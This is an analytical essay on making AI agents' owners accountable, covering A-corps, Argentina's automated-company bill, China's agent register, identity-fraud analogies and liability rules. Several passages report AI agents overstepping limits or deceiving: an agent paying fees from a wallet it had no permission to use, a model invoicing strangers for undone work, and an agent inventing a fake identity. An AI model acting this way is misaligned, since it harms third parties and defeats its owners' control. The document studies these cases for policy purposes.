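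The United States has moved the other way. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to report their real owners to FinCEN, which would keep the names in a private database for the authorities. Reporting began in January 2024, and FinCEN expected about 32 million existing companies to report. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States. Only foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report, and they did not have to name American owners.

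FinCEN's website still listed the exemption in January 2026, according to Arbel and colleagues. The Act remains law, and a federal appeals court upheld it in December 2025, so the Treasury could restore the duty to disclose. But while the exemption lasts, an A-corp's owner would have to disclose more than the owner of an ordinary American company. An owner who wanted to stay hidden could choose an ordinary company and let an AI run it.

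### Is software already allowed to run a company?

Delaware, where many American firms incorporate, requires a corporation's directors to be human. Limited liability companies are more flexible, because their members can agree to run them almost however they like. In a 2014 article, the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that this flexibility already allows software to control such a company, which is a legal person, even though the software is not. The founder would sign an agreement that the company must do whatever a program decides, and would then leave the company.

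Critics object that many states dissolve a company that goes without members for some time, commonly 90 days. Bayern defended the idea of a company without members in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019). The dispute matters little in practice, because a founder can get much the same result by remaining a member and doing nothing. Wyoming and Tennessee also legally recognise organisations run partly by software.

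In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki warned that companies without human controllers would do best in crime and terrorism, because that is where they have the greatest advantage over companies run by people, who can go to prison. A company would also give an algorithm a respectable identity behind which it could trade and build wealth.

LoPucki thought governments were badly placed to respond. Most countries' company laws already allow algorithms to control companies. Governments, especially in the United States, often don't know who controls the companies they register, so they can't tell which ones have no human in charge. If one government tightens its rules, a company can move to another that wants its fees.

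LoPucki favoured a ban, but Arbel and colleagues argue that registered A-corps would help prevent crime. They would eventually require A-corps for agents that deal with the public and enforce the rule at points that agents can't easily avoid, such as access to American markets and computing power.

They give four reasons why voluntary registration would not be enough:

- Bystanders never get the chance to choose whose agent harms them.
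- Dishonest agents can lie about which A-corp they belong to.
- Some customers, such as money launderers, prefer dealing with someone anonymous.
- Other customers would rather not ask, because checking costs money and could lose them a sale.

Agents would therefore have to show a credential, and businesses would have to check it. One possible penalty for skipping the check is joint liability for the harm. This may be the most useful part of the proposal, because it would give the victim a second defendant whom they could probably find and collect damages from.

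A ban and a compulsory register have the same weakness, because both require officials to recognise a company that an AI secretly runs. A company whose human director approves whatever the software suggests has records that look like any other company's. LoPucki is probably right that criminals would prefer such companies, and Arbel and colleagues are probably right that honest users would accept registration. If so, registration would mostly cover people whom victims could already find.

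### Argentina's automated companies

On 29 May 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a bill to replace the country's 1972 company law. The bill would create a category for businesses that AI operates with no human boss, PYMNTS reports in *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). These "automated companies" would have limited liability and tax breaks, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Argentina, nella riforma Milei società gestite dall’AI con responsabilità limitata* (2026).

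Arbel and colleagues discuss the bill in *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The bill would require an automated company to declare its automation in its charter, put the word "Automatizada" in its name, and be liable with its assets for harm its agents cause. They approve of the liability rule but call the naming requirement "a label, not a leash". Without registries, keys or disclosure of owners, they argue, a victim can't work out which company's agents caused the harm.

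They overstate this a little, since the bill includes a national register of companies. At a Senate hearing on 11 August, Débora Cohen, a former head of the national companies inspectorate, said the register would reveal companies in different provinces that legitimately share a name. She added that the bill doesn't specify how to resolve these clashes, according to Senado de la Nación's *CON ABOGADOS Y EMPRENDEDORES, CONTINUÓ EL TRATAMIENTO SOBRE LA LEY GENERAL*. A victim who knew only a company's name might therefore find two possible defendants.

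Federico Sturzenegger, the minister behind the bill, told senators in June that there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe than others (Ybarra (2026), in *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). Muñoz (2026), in *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*, lists critics' concerns about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs. The historian Yuval Noah Harari warned that legal personhood would give AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems.

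The debate stalled, then resumed in committee in August (Ybarra (2026), in *Senado*). Ricardo Nissen, a company lawyer, told the hearing that the bill was useful only for limiting businesspeople's liability so that they answered for nothing. Matías Álvarez, the head of Argentina's financial intelligence unit, replied that the bill would maintain and strengthen the controls on money laundering. Both could be right, because a company can pass a money-laundering check and still be unable to pay its debts.

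The government then conceded the main point. According to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026), Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, announced that every automated company would need someone responsible for it, which rules out a company with no human involvement. But El Día also reports that this could be "a physical or legal person", and that Bullrich wants the management to include at least one legal person capable of controlling the automated systems. Because a company is a legal person, one empty company could be made responsible for another unless the final text requires a human.

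The proposal was still a bill on 2 October, when Abel (2026), in *Milei y el proyecto para crear empresas dirigidas por IA*, dismissed it as more a sign of politicians' and billionaires' fascination with technology than a real business opportunity. A separate bill in the lower house, the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación, *RÉGIMEN DE MODERNIZACIÓN SOCIETARIA, JURISDICCIÓN ÁGIL Y RESPONSABILIDAD HUMANA (SIMOSO)*, would also allow automated companies but is meant to identify their real owners, establish human responsibility and protect third parties. It is also meant to provide registration within 24 hours, which would remove some of the friction that Arbel and colleagues count on to prevent the mass creation of companies.

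### Another defendant or another layer?

Suppose the shop sells six laptops for $6,000 on credit, and the buyer doesn't pay.

| Who bought the laptops | What the shop can collect |
|---|---|
| Ruth herself, through her agent | Up to $6,000, from almost anything she owns |
| Ruth's A-corp, which has $20,000 | $6,000 |
| Ruth's A-corp, which has $500 | $500, unless a court makes Ruth pay the rest |
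| Sam's A-corp, which has $20,000 | $6,000 |
| Sam's A-corp, which has $500 | $500 |

If the A-corp has $20,000, the shop gets its money even when the owner doesn't exist. That is an advantage over a register of people, which is useless if the person is fake. But a fraudster has no reason to leave the money where a court can take it, so he will keep the account empty or move the money out before the bill arrives.

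If the A-corp has almost no money, the company form protects Ruth at the shop's expense. She would have owed the whole $6,000 without it, but now, to collect from her, the shop has to trace the order to the A-corp, trace the A-corp to her, and persuade a court to ignore the company. A bystander might still slightly prefer an A-corp with $500 to an agent that nobody admits to owning.

A company is also a poor substitute for a person when the harm is a crime. A court can fine a company or dissolve it, but the owner can register another the next day. An A-corp is therefore a useful defendant only if the law makes it keep enough money to pay for the harm its agents are likely to do. Without that money, it is mostly another company that has to be traced to find the owner.

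## Which methods of synthetic identity fraud would work against agent identity systems?

Most of the methods would work against at least one of the systems proposed so far. A strict identity check, such as the face scan in China's register, would keep out an invented person like Sam, but not a real person whom someone else has paid to register. People will probably use paid registrants to avoid responsibility for their agents under the strictest systems.

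| Method used against lenders | Equivalent with AI agents | Where it would work | Evidence or analogy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applying for credit so that a bureau opens a file | Registering an agent so that it has a record to show | Registers that don't check who is registering | Evidence that such records multiply, analogy for whether shops would trust them |
| Paying bills on time before a bust-out | Completing small orders before a large unpaid one | Anywhere that trust grows with an agent's record | Analogy |
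| Piggybacking on a stranger's account | Using a parent agent's keys or reputation | Systems in which helper agents share a key | One system's published design, but no reported abuse |
| Credit washing | Falsely claiming that someone hijacked the agent | Anywhere that only the principal has the relevant records | Evidence that agents can be misled, analogy for false claims |
| Applying with a real person's details | Using a straw principal | Every system described so far | Evidence from bank accounts, online accounts and jobs |

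### A record made by registering

A credit bureau opened a file on Sam because he applied for a card, and lenders later took the file as evidence that he existed. Some agent registers could create records that prove just as little. Anyone who controls a web domain can publish a key for a bot, and South and colleagues' design accepts an ordinary email account as proof of identity. Either way, the agent gets a dated record that looks well established after a year.

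Moltbook, a social network for agents, provides some evidence of how quickly such records multiply. According to *Agents of Chaos*, a study of how AI agents fail in realistic settings, 2.6 million agents registered there in its first weeks. Only about 200,000 of the site's agents had a verified human behind them. But nobody on Moltbook was deciding whether to sell goods on credit. The idea that a shop would trust a bare registration is an inference from what lenders did, and shops can learn from the lenders' mistake.

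The method is much weaker against a register that checks people first, as China's does, because a credential then shows that somebody real registered.

### A clean history before the harm

Sam took two and a half years to mature, partly because lenders give more credit to customers with long records. An agent's reputation could grow much faster if shops based it only on the number of completed orders, since an agent can place hundreds in a day. Someone with two agents could also have them trade with each other to build their reputations, much as the New Jersey ring's sham companies reported payments that nobody had made.

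Computer scientists call it a Sybil attack when one party uses many false identities. John Douceur argued in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that without a central authority to vouch for each identity, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic conditions. A rating service could therefore count only orders between agents with different verified principals. That would make a false history harder to build, because the fraudster would need a second person.

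Agents' histories also have a weakness that credit files lack, because the record belongs to a key, and whoever controls the key can replace the model behind it overnight. Suppose Ruth's agent completes 300 orders without a mistake, and she then switches to a cheaper model that makes many mistakes. The shop still sees the same key and excellent record. A fraudster could make the switch deliberately, or sell the key.

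### Keys from a parent agent

Piggybacking worked because credit-scoring models gave a newly added user the account's whole history. An agent's sub-agents could get the same advantage. In China's register, sub-agents can share their parent's keys, so a shop that trusts the parent will also trust a sub-agent that has just started. Arbel and colleagues cite Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that can direct up to 100 sub-agents.

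This is better evidence than a comparison with lending because the system's builders describe the weakness themselves. They do not report anyone exploiting it, but they wrote before the launch.

Lending a key, however, is riskier than lending a credit history. The woman who added Sam to her credit card account owed nothing when he defaulted on his own cards. If she let a stranger's agent share her agent's key, tracing that agent's actions would lead to her. An AI that runs an A-corp would have a similar reason to be careful with permissions, but a person with no money or reputation has much less.

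Giving every helper its own key would let shops treat new helpers as new.

### Blaming a hijacker

A principal who doesn't want to pay could claim that someone had hijacked her agent, which would be the equivalent of credit washing.

Shops can't dismiss such claims, because some will be true. The test agents in *Agents of Chaos* obeyed people who were not their owners and were vulnerable to identity spoofing. An agent can also misuse a key without any outside attacker. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* that an internal OpenAI model was working on a cryptocurrency trading app on 26 June when it failed to get free test tokens. It then paid its fees from a wallet it had no permission to use. The tokens were worth very little, but the case shows that a payment can come from an owner's wallet without the owner's agreement.

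To judge a principal's claim that someone took control of her agent, the shop needs to know what happened inside the agent. In China's system, agents run on the principal's own computer, phone or cloud account rather than on a central platform. The shop keeps proof of the order, but the principal has the records that would show whether someone took control, and she gains if the shop believes her. He et al. also leave hacked devices out of their threat model, the attackers and dangers their design must handle.

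Disputes should be easier to settle when a company hosts the agent, because the company has its own logs and doesn't owe the shop for the laptops. But the company may still be reluctant to admit that its security failed.

The prediction that customers will falsely claim that their agents were hijacked is based on TransUnion's figures for credit disputes. To get similar figures for agents, someone would have to record hijacking claims and follow the people who made them.

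### The right name and the wrong person

Suppose Jun, a student with $300 in the bank, accepts money from a man he met online to register some AI agents. Jun passes the app's face scan, and the man gives the agents their instructions. One agent orders six laptops on credit, and nobody pays. The shop persuades a legal authority to start a trace, which leads to Jun. Every step of the trace is correct, but Jun did not choose the laptops, does not have them and cannot pay for them.

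He and colleagues include this method in their threat model as the "straw-principal launderer". The launderer pays or coerces a real person to act as the principal, or steals a real person's identity. Tracing the agent then leads to someone who is not responsible or cannot pay a judgment. Better cryptography does not help, because the binding between the agent and that person is genuine and "the deception is social".

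The paper concludes that finding the responsible person may take a second step outside the system. In Jun's case, investigators would use ordinary detective work to find out who paid him, whose computer ran the agents and where the parcels went. Without a register they would be in roughly the same position, except that they would not have a witness.

Jun's case is also awkward for two other claims in the paper:

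- It describes linking an agent as the moment when a principal knowingly accepts accountability. That is reasonable if Jun took money and understood the deal, but not if someone threatened him.
- It argues that nobody can frame an innocent principal for an action he did not authorise, because an attacker can't forge a binding. But someone who coerces Jun has no need to forge one, and a thief with good face-swapping software might pass the scan without him.

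The problem is not specific to China. NIST's highest level of identity proofing would confirm Jun's identity, an A-corp registry would accurately list him as an owner, and a bank would be right to believe his passport. These checks establish who Jun is, but not who will control the agent next week.

### How easily can someone buy a name?

He and colleagues assume that a black market will appear because they believe every real-name registration system has produced a trade in verified accounts. They cite two studies to support this.

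In *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Kurt Thomas and colleagues followed 27 sellers of fake Twitter accounts for ten months. The accounts typically cost about four cents each. In the months they were active, these sellers appeared to have registered 10 to 20 percent of all accounts Twitter later flagged for spam. The study shows that people will mass-produce accounts when the checks are cheap to pass, but it is weak evidence about real-name systems because Twitter did not make users prove their names.

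The other, by Jyh-An Lee and Ching-Yi Liu (2016), is more relevant because it concerns China's rules requiring people to register for online services under their real names. If those rules led to a trade in verified accounts, as He and colleagues say, an agent register in China would probably lead to one too.

Stricter checks raise the price of accounts. The verified cryptocurrency accounts in the AMLTRIX study cost thousands of times as much as a Twitter account did in 2013, although the two products are very different. But paying a few hundred dollars for a name will often be worth it to a fraudster.

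Money mules are a closer parallel. A money mule lets criminals move money through his own bank account, so the bank may have checked his identity correctly and still not know whose money it is handling. In 2023 Europol, the European Union's police agency, announced that an international operation had identified 10,759 mules and 474 recruiters, or about 23 mules for each recruiter. Some of that gap exists because one recruiter can use many mules, but we would also expect a gap if investigators usually reach the named account holder first.

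Employers have the same problem with remote workers. According to PYMNTS's *Fake Employees Are Banks' Newest Insider Threat* (2026), a US court sentenced two people in April 2026 for placing workers in more than 100 American companies under the stolen identities of more than 80 Americans. The scheme earned over $5 million for North Korea's government. The names belonged to real people, so a background check could find no problems even though somebody else was doing the work.

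Those 80 people were victims of theft, but others lend their identities willingly. In November 2025 the US Justice Department announced guilty pleas from three Americans who had let overseas IT workers use their identities. Two also took drug tests on the workers' behalf. Employers paid about $1.28 million in salaries. The three Americans received at least $59,000 between them, around 5 percent of that, and one received $3,450.

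These cases are good evidence that people will sell or lose control of a verified identity, and that the price can be small compared with what the identity earns someone else. They don't show how common straw principals will be among agent owners, because a job or a bank account pays off reliably, whereas many agents will have access to nothing worth stealing.

### The cost per agent

Because China's register requires only one face scan per person, extra agents cost a straw principal very little.

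Suppose, for illustration, that it costs $300 to recruit Jun and $20 each time he scans his face, and that linking an agent costs nothing. If one scan covers all his agents, the cost per agent is $320 divided by the number of agents, which falls towards zero. If every agent needs its own scan, the cost per agent is $20 plus $300 divided by the number of agents, so it never falls below $20. If one scan covers all of a person's agents but each person is capped at ten, the man needs another straw principal for every ten agents, and the cost per agent never falls below $32.

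| Number of agents | One scan for all | One scan per agent | Cap of ten per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $320 | $320 | $320 |
| 10 | $32 | $50 | $32 |
| 100 | $3.20 | $23 | $32 |
| 1,000 | $0.32 | $20.30 | $32 |

Whether this matters depends on how much each agent can steal. If an agent can get only a $5 welcome bonus before the service blocks it, the man profits under the one-scan rule once he has more than 64 agents, but always loses money under the other two rules. If each agent can get $6,000 of laptops on credit, the fraud is profitable under all three rules from the first agent. Repeated scans and caps therefore help against petty abuse on a large scale, but the shop does better to limit a new customer's credit if the threat is a single large fraud.

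A cap also makes it more likely that someone will report the fraud. To run 1,000 agents, the man would need 100 straw principals. If each had an independent 2 percent chance of going to the police, the chance that all 100 would stay silent would be about 13 percent, compared with 98 percent for Jun alone.

Honest firms would bear some of the burden. If a delivery company starts 1,000 agents a day and each scan takes a minute, its staff would spend almost 17 hours a day looking into a camera. A higher cap for established companies would avoid this, but it would give fraudsters more reason to buy one.

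### Where agents are easier to control than borrowers

Each of Sam's banks approved him once and then had little idea what he was doing at the other three, and he had two weeks to empty his cards. A service can check an agent's credential at every action, and the issuer can revoke it at any time, so an agent that starts sending spam could lose access within minutes.

But revocation works only after someone has noticed a problem. Suppose an agent orders laptops from 200 shops in one afternoon, all on thirty days' credit. Every signature is valid, and the first missed payment comes a month later. Cancelling the credential then protects other shops but doesn't recover anything for those 200. And if the government cuts off all of Jun's agents, the man behind them can continue by finding another student.

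Most commercial agents will probably belong to firms that already have customers, assets and insurance. Synthetic identities are rare even in lending, but they could be more common among agents because one false principal can register hundreds of agents.

Much of the harm will also surprise the principal as much as the victim. T54, a team working on agents and finance, argues that better training can make an agent's mistakes rarer but cannot eliminate them (Fortune, 2026). When an agent can access a brokerage account, one mistake can cause an immediate loss.

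In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven models $300, an unlocked computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None earned anything, but one, Qwen 3.8, billed strangers $12,431 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices. The company published the results under its own name, so the principal would have been easy to find.

In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) simulated an economy of small businesses run by agents. Many of the businesses went bankrupt, and the agents often chose harmful ways of recovering their losses. An identity system could have correctly named each agent's principal, but the principal would not have planned the harm, so lenders' experience with Sam is of little help here.

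### Agents without a human accomplice

Identity checks may do more to stop an agent acting alone than to stop a fraudster who uses one. In a 2026 test by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, identity checks stopped an agent that had been told to earn money, but a human accomplice could have completed them on its behalf. Bottleneck Labs gave its agents money and an equipped computer, and one of them was soon sending invoices.

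An agent may also try to invent a person. In Inverted Passion's *Asking agents to make money to survive*, two agents told to make money "by any means necessary" looked for work on a simulated internet. One made up a name, birth date, address and phone number when a work platform asked for its real identity. The other decided to stay honest. Each agent was run only once, and both suspected a simulation, so the experiment can't show how often this would happen. But Scientific American reports that an agent in a test by Britain's AI Security Institute also created fake online identities.

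If such an agent passed a real check, software would have invented another Sam. The victim would have to trace the false name to a principal who might not know it existed.

Banks and brokers can act as gatekeepers because they can refuse services that an agent needs. Charles Schwab, an American brokerage, blocks Meta's Muse from moving customers' money. According to *After Muse Launch, U.S. Banks Are Saying Hell No to AI Agents* (McKay, 2026), Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, objected to customers handing over their passwords and asked, "something could go wrong and who's liable?" He said the number of agents Schwab detects and rejects each week had not yet reached the hundreds. That count excludes any agent that Schwab mistook for a customer.

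### Payments outside the banks

Such gatekeepers matter less if agents can pay without a bank. A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency designed to keep a steady value, usually one US dollar. Its owner holds it in a digital wallet controlled by a private key, which software can generate without proof of identity.

In May 2025 the cryptocurrency company Coinbase launched x402, a protocol that lets software pay for online services in stablecoins. By December the project reported more than 100 million payments. This is rapid growth, but the figure includes payments by ordinary apps as well as agents, and many small payments can add up to very little money.

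Estimates of how many agents are involved are even less reliable. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency* (2025) cites an estimate that up to a million agents use blockchains, the shared ledgers that record cryptocurrency payments, and a prediction of a trillion by 2040. The prediction comes from Paolo Ardoino, who runs Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin.

A shop that is paid in stablecoins before it ships an order has no debt to collect, so it may not care who the customer is. The danger is mainly to other people. In a hypothetical example from the same paper, an agent told to increase its cryptocurrency holdings sets up a pyramid scheme as a smart contract, a program that runs automatically on a blockchain. Investors would lose money, and the authorities might find the scheme technically difficult to shut down.

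Many exchanges run KYC checks before they convert stablecoins to dollars, but an agent that spends its coins on computing power may never need an exchange. The GENIUS Act, a US law enacted in July 2025, requires the stablecoin issuers it licenses to be able to freeze coins when they receive a lawful order. Freezing a wallet can stop an agent from spending, but the issuer may have no record of who owns the wallet.

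## Who should pay when the named person is fake, innocent or penniless?

A victim who traces an agent to Sam or Jun still needs someone to pay for the harm. The best candidates are firms that could have prevented it and can afford to pay, such as the company that checked the principal's identity. Evidence from card payments and bank transfers suggests that shifting losses to such firms can reduce fraud, although some fraud may move elsewhere. Strangers whom an agent injures need more protection than that, because they never chose to deal with the agent.

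### Why finding someone may not deter anyone

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses people who can't pay for all the harm they cause. An owner with $30,000 treats an accident that costs $100,000 like one that costs $30,000, because she can't lose more than she has. She therefore takes too many risks and too few precautions. She also has little reason to buy insurance, since 70% of the premium for $100,000 of cover would pay for losses she would never bear.

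In a later article, Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, expressed an injurer's expected payment as the chance of harm times the smaller of the harm and the injurer's assets. That model assumes the victim always finds the injurer, which is unrealistic for AI agents. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, propose treating defendants who can't be found separately from those who can't pay. Once the harm has happened, both problems fit into one formula:

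**expected cost to the wrongdoer = chance of reaching the wrongdoer × the smaller of damages and reachable wealth**

Reachable wealth is whatever a court can take. A perfect register of agents could ensure that a court can always reach someone, but it would not make that person any wealthier.

The liability rule also affects how much care an owner takes when she can't pay for all the harm she might cause. Suppose an owner with $30,000 could spend $500 to cut the risk of a $100,000 accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. The precaution would reduce expected harm by $1,000. Under strict liability, it would lower her expected payment by only $300, from $600 to $300, so she wouldn't take it. Under negligence, taking it would free her from liability and save her the full $600 in expected payments, so she would. Shavell concludes that limited assets weaken the incentive to take care less under negligence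 than under strict liability, though an owner with only $10,000 would skip the precaution under either rule.

### A firm, a student and a bond

Suppose an agent does $50,000 of damage to a stranger's computers. In one version, the agent belongs to a delivery firm with $2 million. In another, it is registered to Jun, who has $300, but controlled by a man who has $20,000. Investigators have a 90 percent chance of tracing the agent to its registered principal and a 5 percent chance of finding the man behind Jun. In a third version, the man had to deposit his $20,000 as a bond before the agent could operate.

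| Who might pay | Chance of reaching the money | Smaller of damages and reachable wealth | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The delivery firm | 90% | $50,000 | $45,000 |
| Jun | 90% | $300 | $270 |
| The man behind Jun, without a bond | 5% | $20,000 | $1,000 |
| The man behind Jun, with a bond | 90% | $20,000 | $18,000 |

Tracing Jun with certainty would raise his expected cost by $30 and wouldn't change the man's. The bond makes the victim 18 times as likely to get the man's $20,000, because nobody has to find him first. It still leaves $30,000 of the damage unpaid, and the victim can't collect from it if the agent left no evidence linking itself to the bond.

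Prison can deter people with no money, as Shavell notes. But the police would have to catch the man first, and they have the same 5 percent chance of finding him.

### Lenders can set a price

Sam's banks chose to lend to him. A bank that lends $6,000 to each of 100 customers and expects two of them to vanish can recover the loss by charging the other 98 about $122 extra. It can also start new customers with a $300 limit or refuse to lend to them. A shop that sells laptops on credit has much the same choices.

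The stranger with the damaged computers had none of them. Shavell makes a similar distinction for firms. If a firm can harm only its own customers, legally requiring it to hold assets or insurance tends to do more harm than good, because customers will pay less for a risky product and the firm already has a reason to make it safer. This depends on how much customers know about the risk. Strangers can't influence the firm through the price, however much they know.

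So there is a good case for compulsory insurance against damage that agents do to strangers. The case for making every owner guarantee the bills her agent runs up is weaker, because shops can ask for payment first.

### Charging whoever checked the identity

If the principal is Sam, the natural party to charge is the identity provider that accepted him. Unlike Sam, it exists and probably has money, and it could have checked more carefully. If one in 1,000 of its customers were fake and each fake cost a shop $6,000, the provider would have to add $6 to the price of a check to cover the losses, and it would save money by finding a cheaper way to catch the fakes.

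The same rule suits stolen identities. If a thief uses a woman's name, she should owe nothing, and the provider should have confirmed that she was the applicant.

Jun's case is harder because the provider identified him correctly. If the provider pays only for careless checks, the victim gets nothing from it. If it pays regardless of fault, it becomes the insurer of everyone it verifies and may start refusing students. But it might also notice that twenty students' agents all run on the same computer, which no single victim could see.

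### What happened when card fraud changed hands

In October 2015, American card networks shifted liability for counterfeit fraud on chip cards to shops without chip-reading terminals (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas, 2018). Criminals had been copying the magnetic stripes of cards. Chips are much harder to copy, but they don't help if the shop's terminal still reads the stripe.

Counterfeit fraud fell by as much as 75 percent between December 2015 and March 2018, but by 46 percent across all American merchants, according to Visa figures reported in Fox Business' *Why U.S. Counterfeit Credit Card Fraud Is Down 75%*. The larger figure probably covers merchants that had fully switched to chips, since Visa (2019) reports those separately.

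The results for debit cards are more mixed. The Kansas City Fed (2025), a regional branch of the US central bank, compared two kinds of network. On single-message networks, which approve and settle a payment in one step, counterfeit fraud rose from $3.20 per $10,000 of in-person spending in 2015 to $4.40 in 2017, then fell to $1.70 in 2021. It did not fall on dual-message networks, which use two steps, and chips alone can't explain that difference.

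Another article from the Kansas City Fed casts doubt on the common explanation of the change, that the fraud simply moved online, where a chip offers no protection. On single-message networks, fraud in purchases made without the card present rose by more than $6 per $10,000 in the two years before the shift and by less than $3 in the two years after it, then fell from 2017 to 2019. The article suggests that criminals had limited reason to move, because they could still copy stripes and use them in person.

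The shift gave shops a reason to buy a specific device that worked, but identity providers can't buy a device that detects the man behind Jun.

### Britain splits the loss

A British rule introduced in October 2024 is a closer test. It covers authorised push payment (APP) scams, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money from her own account, often to a money mule's. The victim's bank and the receiving bank now each pay half of the refund. The receiving bank therefore pays even if it identified the mule correctly, much as a strict rule would make an identity provider pay for Jun.

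Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud* explains that the rule caps refunds at £85,000 and excludes card payments, international transfers and cryptocurrency. A bank can also refuse to refund a customer who was complicit or particularly careless.

Before the rule, the fraud rate at smaller receiving firms was 41 times that of the 14 largest banking groups, according to the Payment Systems Regulator, or PSR (2026). Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the regulator, found that the value of scams was about 21 percent lower in the rule's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The firms with the worst records improved most.

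We would expect that pattern if the rule worked, but unusually bad results also tend to improve on their own. Every firm came under the rule at once, so Frontier had no comparison group. It also could not count long-running scams, such as fake investments, that victims had not yet discovered.

Preventing fraud and handling claims cost the firms an extra £44 million to £56 million a year. Some of the fraud may also have moved to international payments, which the rule doesn't cover. Slides accompanying Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of the PSR's APP scam policies* (2026) show that annual losses on those payments are £39 million higher than in 2023. If the rule caused that whole increase, the net fall in fraud would be only £34 million, less than the extra costs. But international scams might have grown anyway, and nobody knows how much of the increase the rule caused.

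The benefit to victims is clearer. Firms refunded 88 percent of eligible losses, or £316 million, in the 18 months to the end of March 2026 (PSR, 2026). They rejected only 3 percent of claims on the grounds that the customer had taken too little care, and the regulator found no sign that people had become significantly less cautious.

UK Finance, the banks' trade association, publishes less encouraging figures. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that APP losses rose 22 percent in the first half of 2026 and that victims got back 65 percent. These figures don't contradict Frontier's, because they include international payments and larger companies, and they count a scam when the bank closes the case, which may be long after it happened.

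UK Finance (2026) objects that only banks refund victims and that this "is not stopping fraud". Banks have an interest in sharing the cost, but 58 percent of the cases in their figures began on online platforms, which do not contribute to refunds. The regulator planned to consult on changes in December 2026 and decide in May 2027. The PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) includes collecting data on the platforms that fraudsters use, but not making those platforms pay.

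### When should a gatekeeper be liable?

A platform that carries a fraudulent advertisement might have been able to prevent the fraud, even though it did not commit it. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should hold such firms liable, as it sometimes does the accountants and lawyers of dishonest clients.

Kraakman's test is demanding. The misconduct must be serious, and ordinary penalties must fail to deter it. The gatekeeper must not already have enough reason of its own to intervene. It must also be able to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost and stop it reliably, even when wrongdoers look for a more lenient firm.

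Straw principals meet the condition that ordinary penalties fail to deter, since $1,000 will not stop a man who expects to steal $6,000. Detecting them is harder. A bank can see that one person finances twenty students' agents, but an internet provider sees mostly encrypted traffic. The law could reasonably require the bank to investigate such patterns and make it pay if it ignores them. Making the internet provider pay for harm it can't see would raise its prices without preventing much of that harm.

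### Checks by computing providers

Every agent needs a computer, so the cloud companies that rent out computing power look like promising gatekeepers. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities. The proposal would also have required them to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

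In January 2025, President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal, and the department had not issued a final rule by mid-2025. The proposal itself imposed no duties, so cloud companies' identity checks depended mainly on their own policies, along with sanctions and export controls.

Even if finalized, the proposal would have been a poor way to find an agent's principal. It did not require identity checks on American customers, and it targeted hackers and the training of powerful models, not unpaid bills.

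Some agents can operate with few gatekeepers. Suppose the man behind Jun downloads an open model, runs it on a computer at home and pays for services in stablecoins. No developer keeps a log of what the agent does, no cloud company can switch it off, and no bank has checked him. The firms it deals with are the main ones that can still refuse it, but that doesn't stop an agent from breaking into a computer.

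The largest open models are too big for an ordinary home computer, so he would have to rent computing power or accept a less capable agent. That helps, but a small model can still send false invoices.

### Bonds and compulsory insurance

A bond works even when the principal is fake, a front for someone else, or penniless, because the money has already been deposited. But it excludes people who can't afford the deposit.

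Shavell shows how insurance can do better. Suppose, with his figures scaled up, that an agent has a 10 percent chance of doing $100,000 of damage, which is an expected cost of $10,000. Users who would gain $15,000 from running it should do so, but those who would gain only $5,000 should not.

A required bond of $50,000 would discourage the users with little to gain, because each would expect to lose at least $5,000. But it would also exclude a woman who would gain $15,000 but has only $20,000 in savings. Insurance for the full $100,000 would cost her $10,000, ignoring the insurer's expenses, so she could afford to run the agent. The users who would gain only $5,000 would still stay away.

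Insurance can also make owners more careful if the insurer can see what they do. By Shavell's figures, an owner with $100,000 and no insurance gains $100 by cutting the risk of a disaster costing more than that by a tenth of a percentage point. If she has $500,000 of cover and the insurer notices the improvement, her premium falls by $500. If the insurer can't see it, cover makes her less careful, and requiring a bond may be better.

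An insurer could inspect agents fairly easily by requiring signed spending limits and complete logs. It would also need to know when an owner switches to a cheaper model.

Insurance suits accidents better than fraud. Liability policies normally exclude deliberate harm, so a policy on Sam's agent might pay nothing after a bust-out. The law would have to make the insurer pay the victim anyway and then pursue the fraudster. That would give insurers a strong reason to check their customers' identities.

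### Low limits for newcomers

Shops could instead limit what a new principal can spend on credit until she has a record of paying. If the limit were $100, the man behind Jun would need 60 straw principals to steal $6,000 of laptops. They would cost him $19,200 at the earlier example's price of $320 each.

Someone would have to keep a running total across all shops, as with authority split among sub-agents. Otherwise one principal could take $100 from each of 60 shops. A patient fraudster could also pay promptly for two years, as Sam's inventor did, or buy an account from someone who had.

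A spending limit does little for strangers. An agent with $5 can publish a false accusation or delete a company's files.

### A fund for everyone else

Some victims will find no bond, insurer or solvent company to pay them. People injured by hit-and-run drivers have the same problem, and Shavell describes two solutions. Several American states make drivers buy insurance against being hit by someone uninsured, and some have created public funds that pay when the person at fault can't. In Britain, motor insurers jointly fund a body that compensates victims of uninsured and untraced drivers.

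A levy on registered agents could finance something similar. If each year one agent in 10,000 did $50,000 of damage that nobody else paid for, the annual levy would be $5 per agent, plus running costs. A fund might also be cheaper than going to court. Shavell cites an American survey in which victims received 42 percent of what defendants paid, and lawyers and others took the rest.

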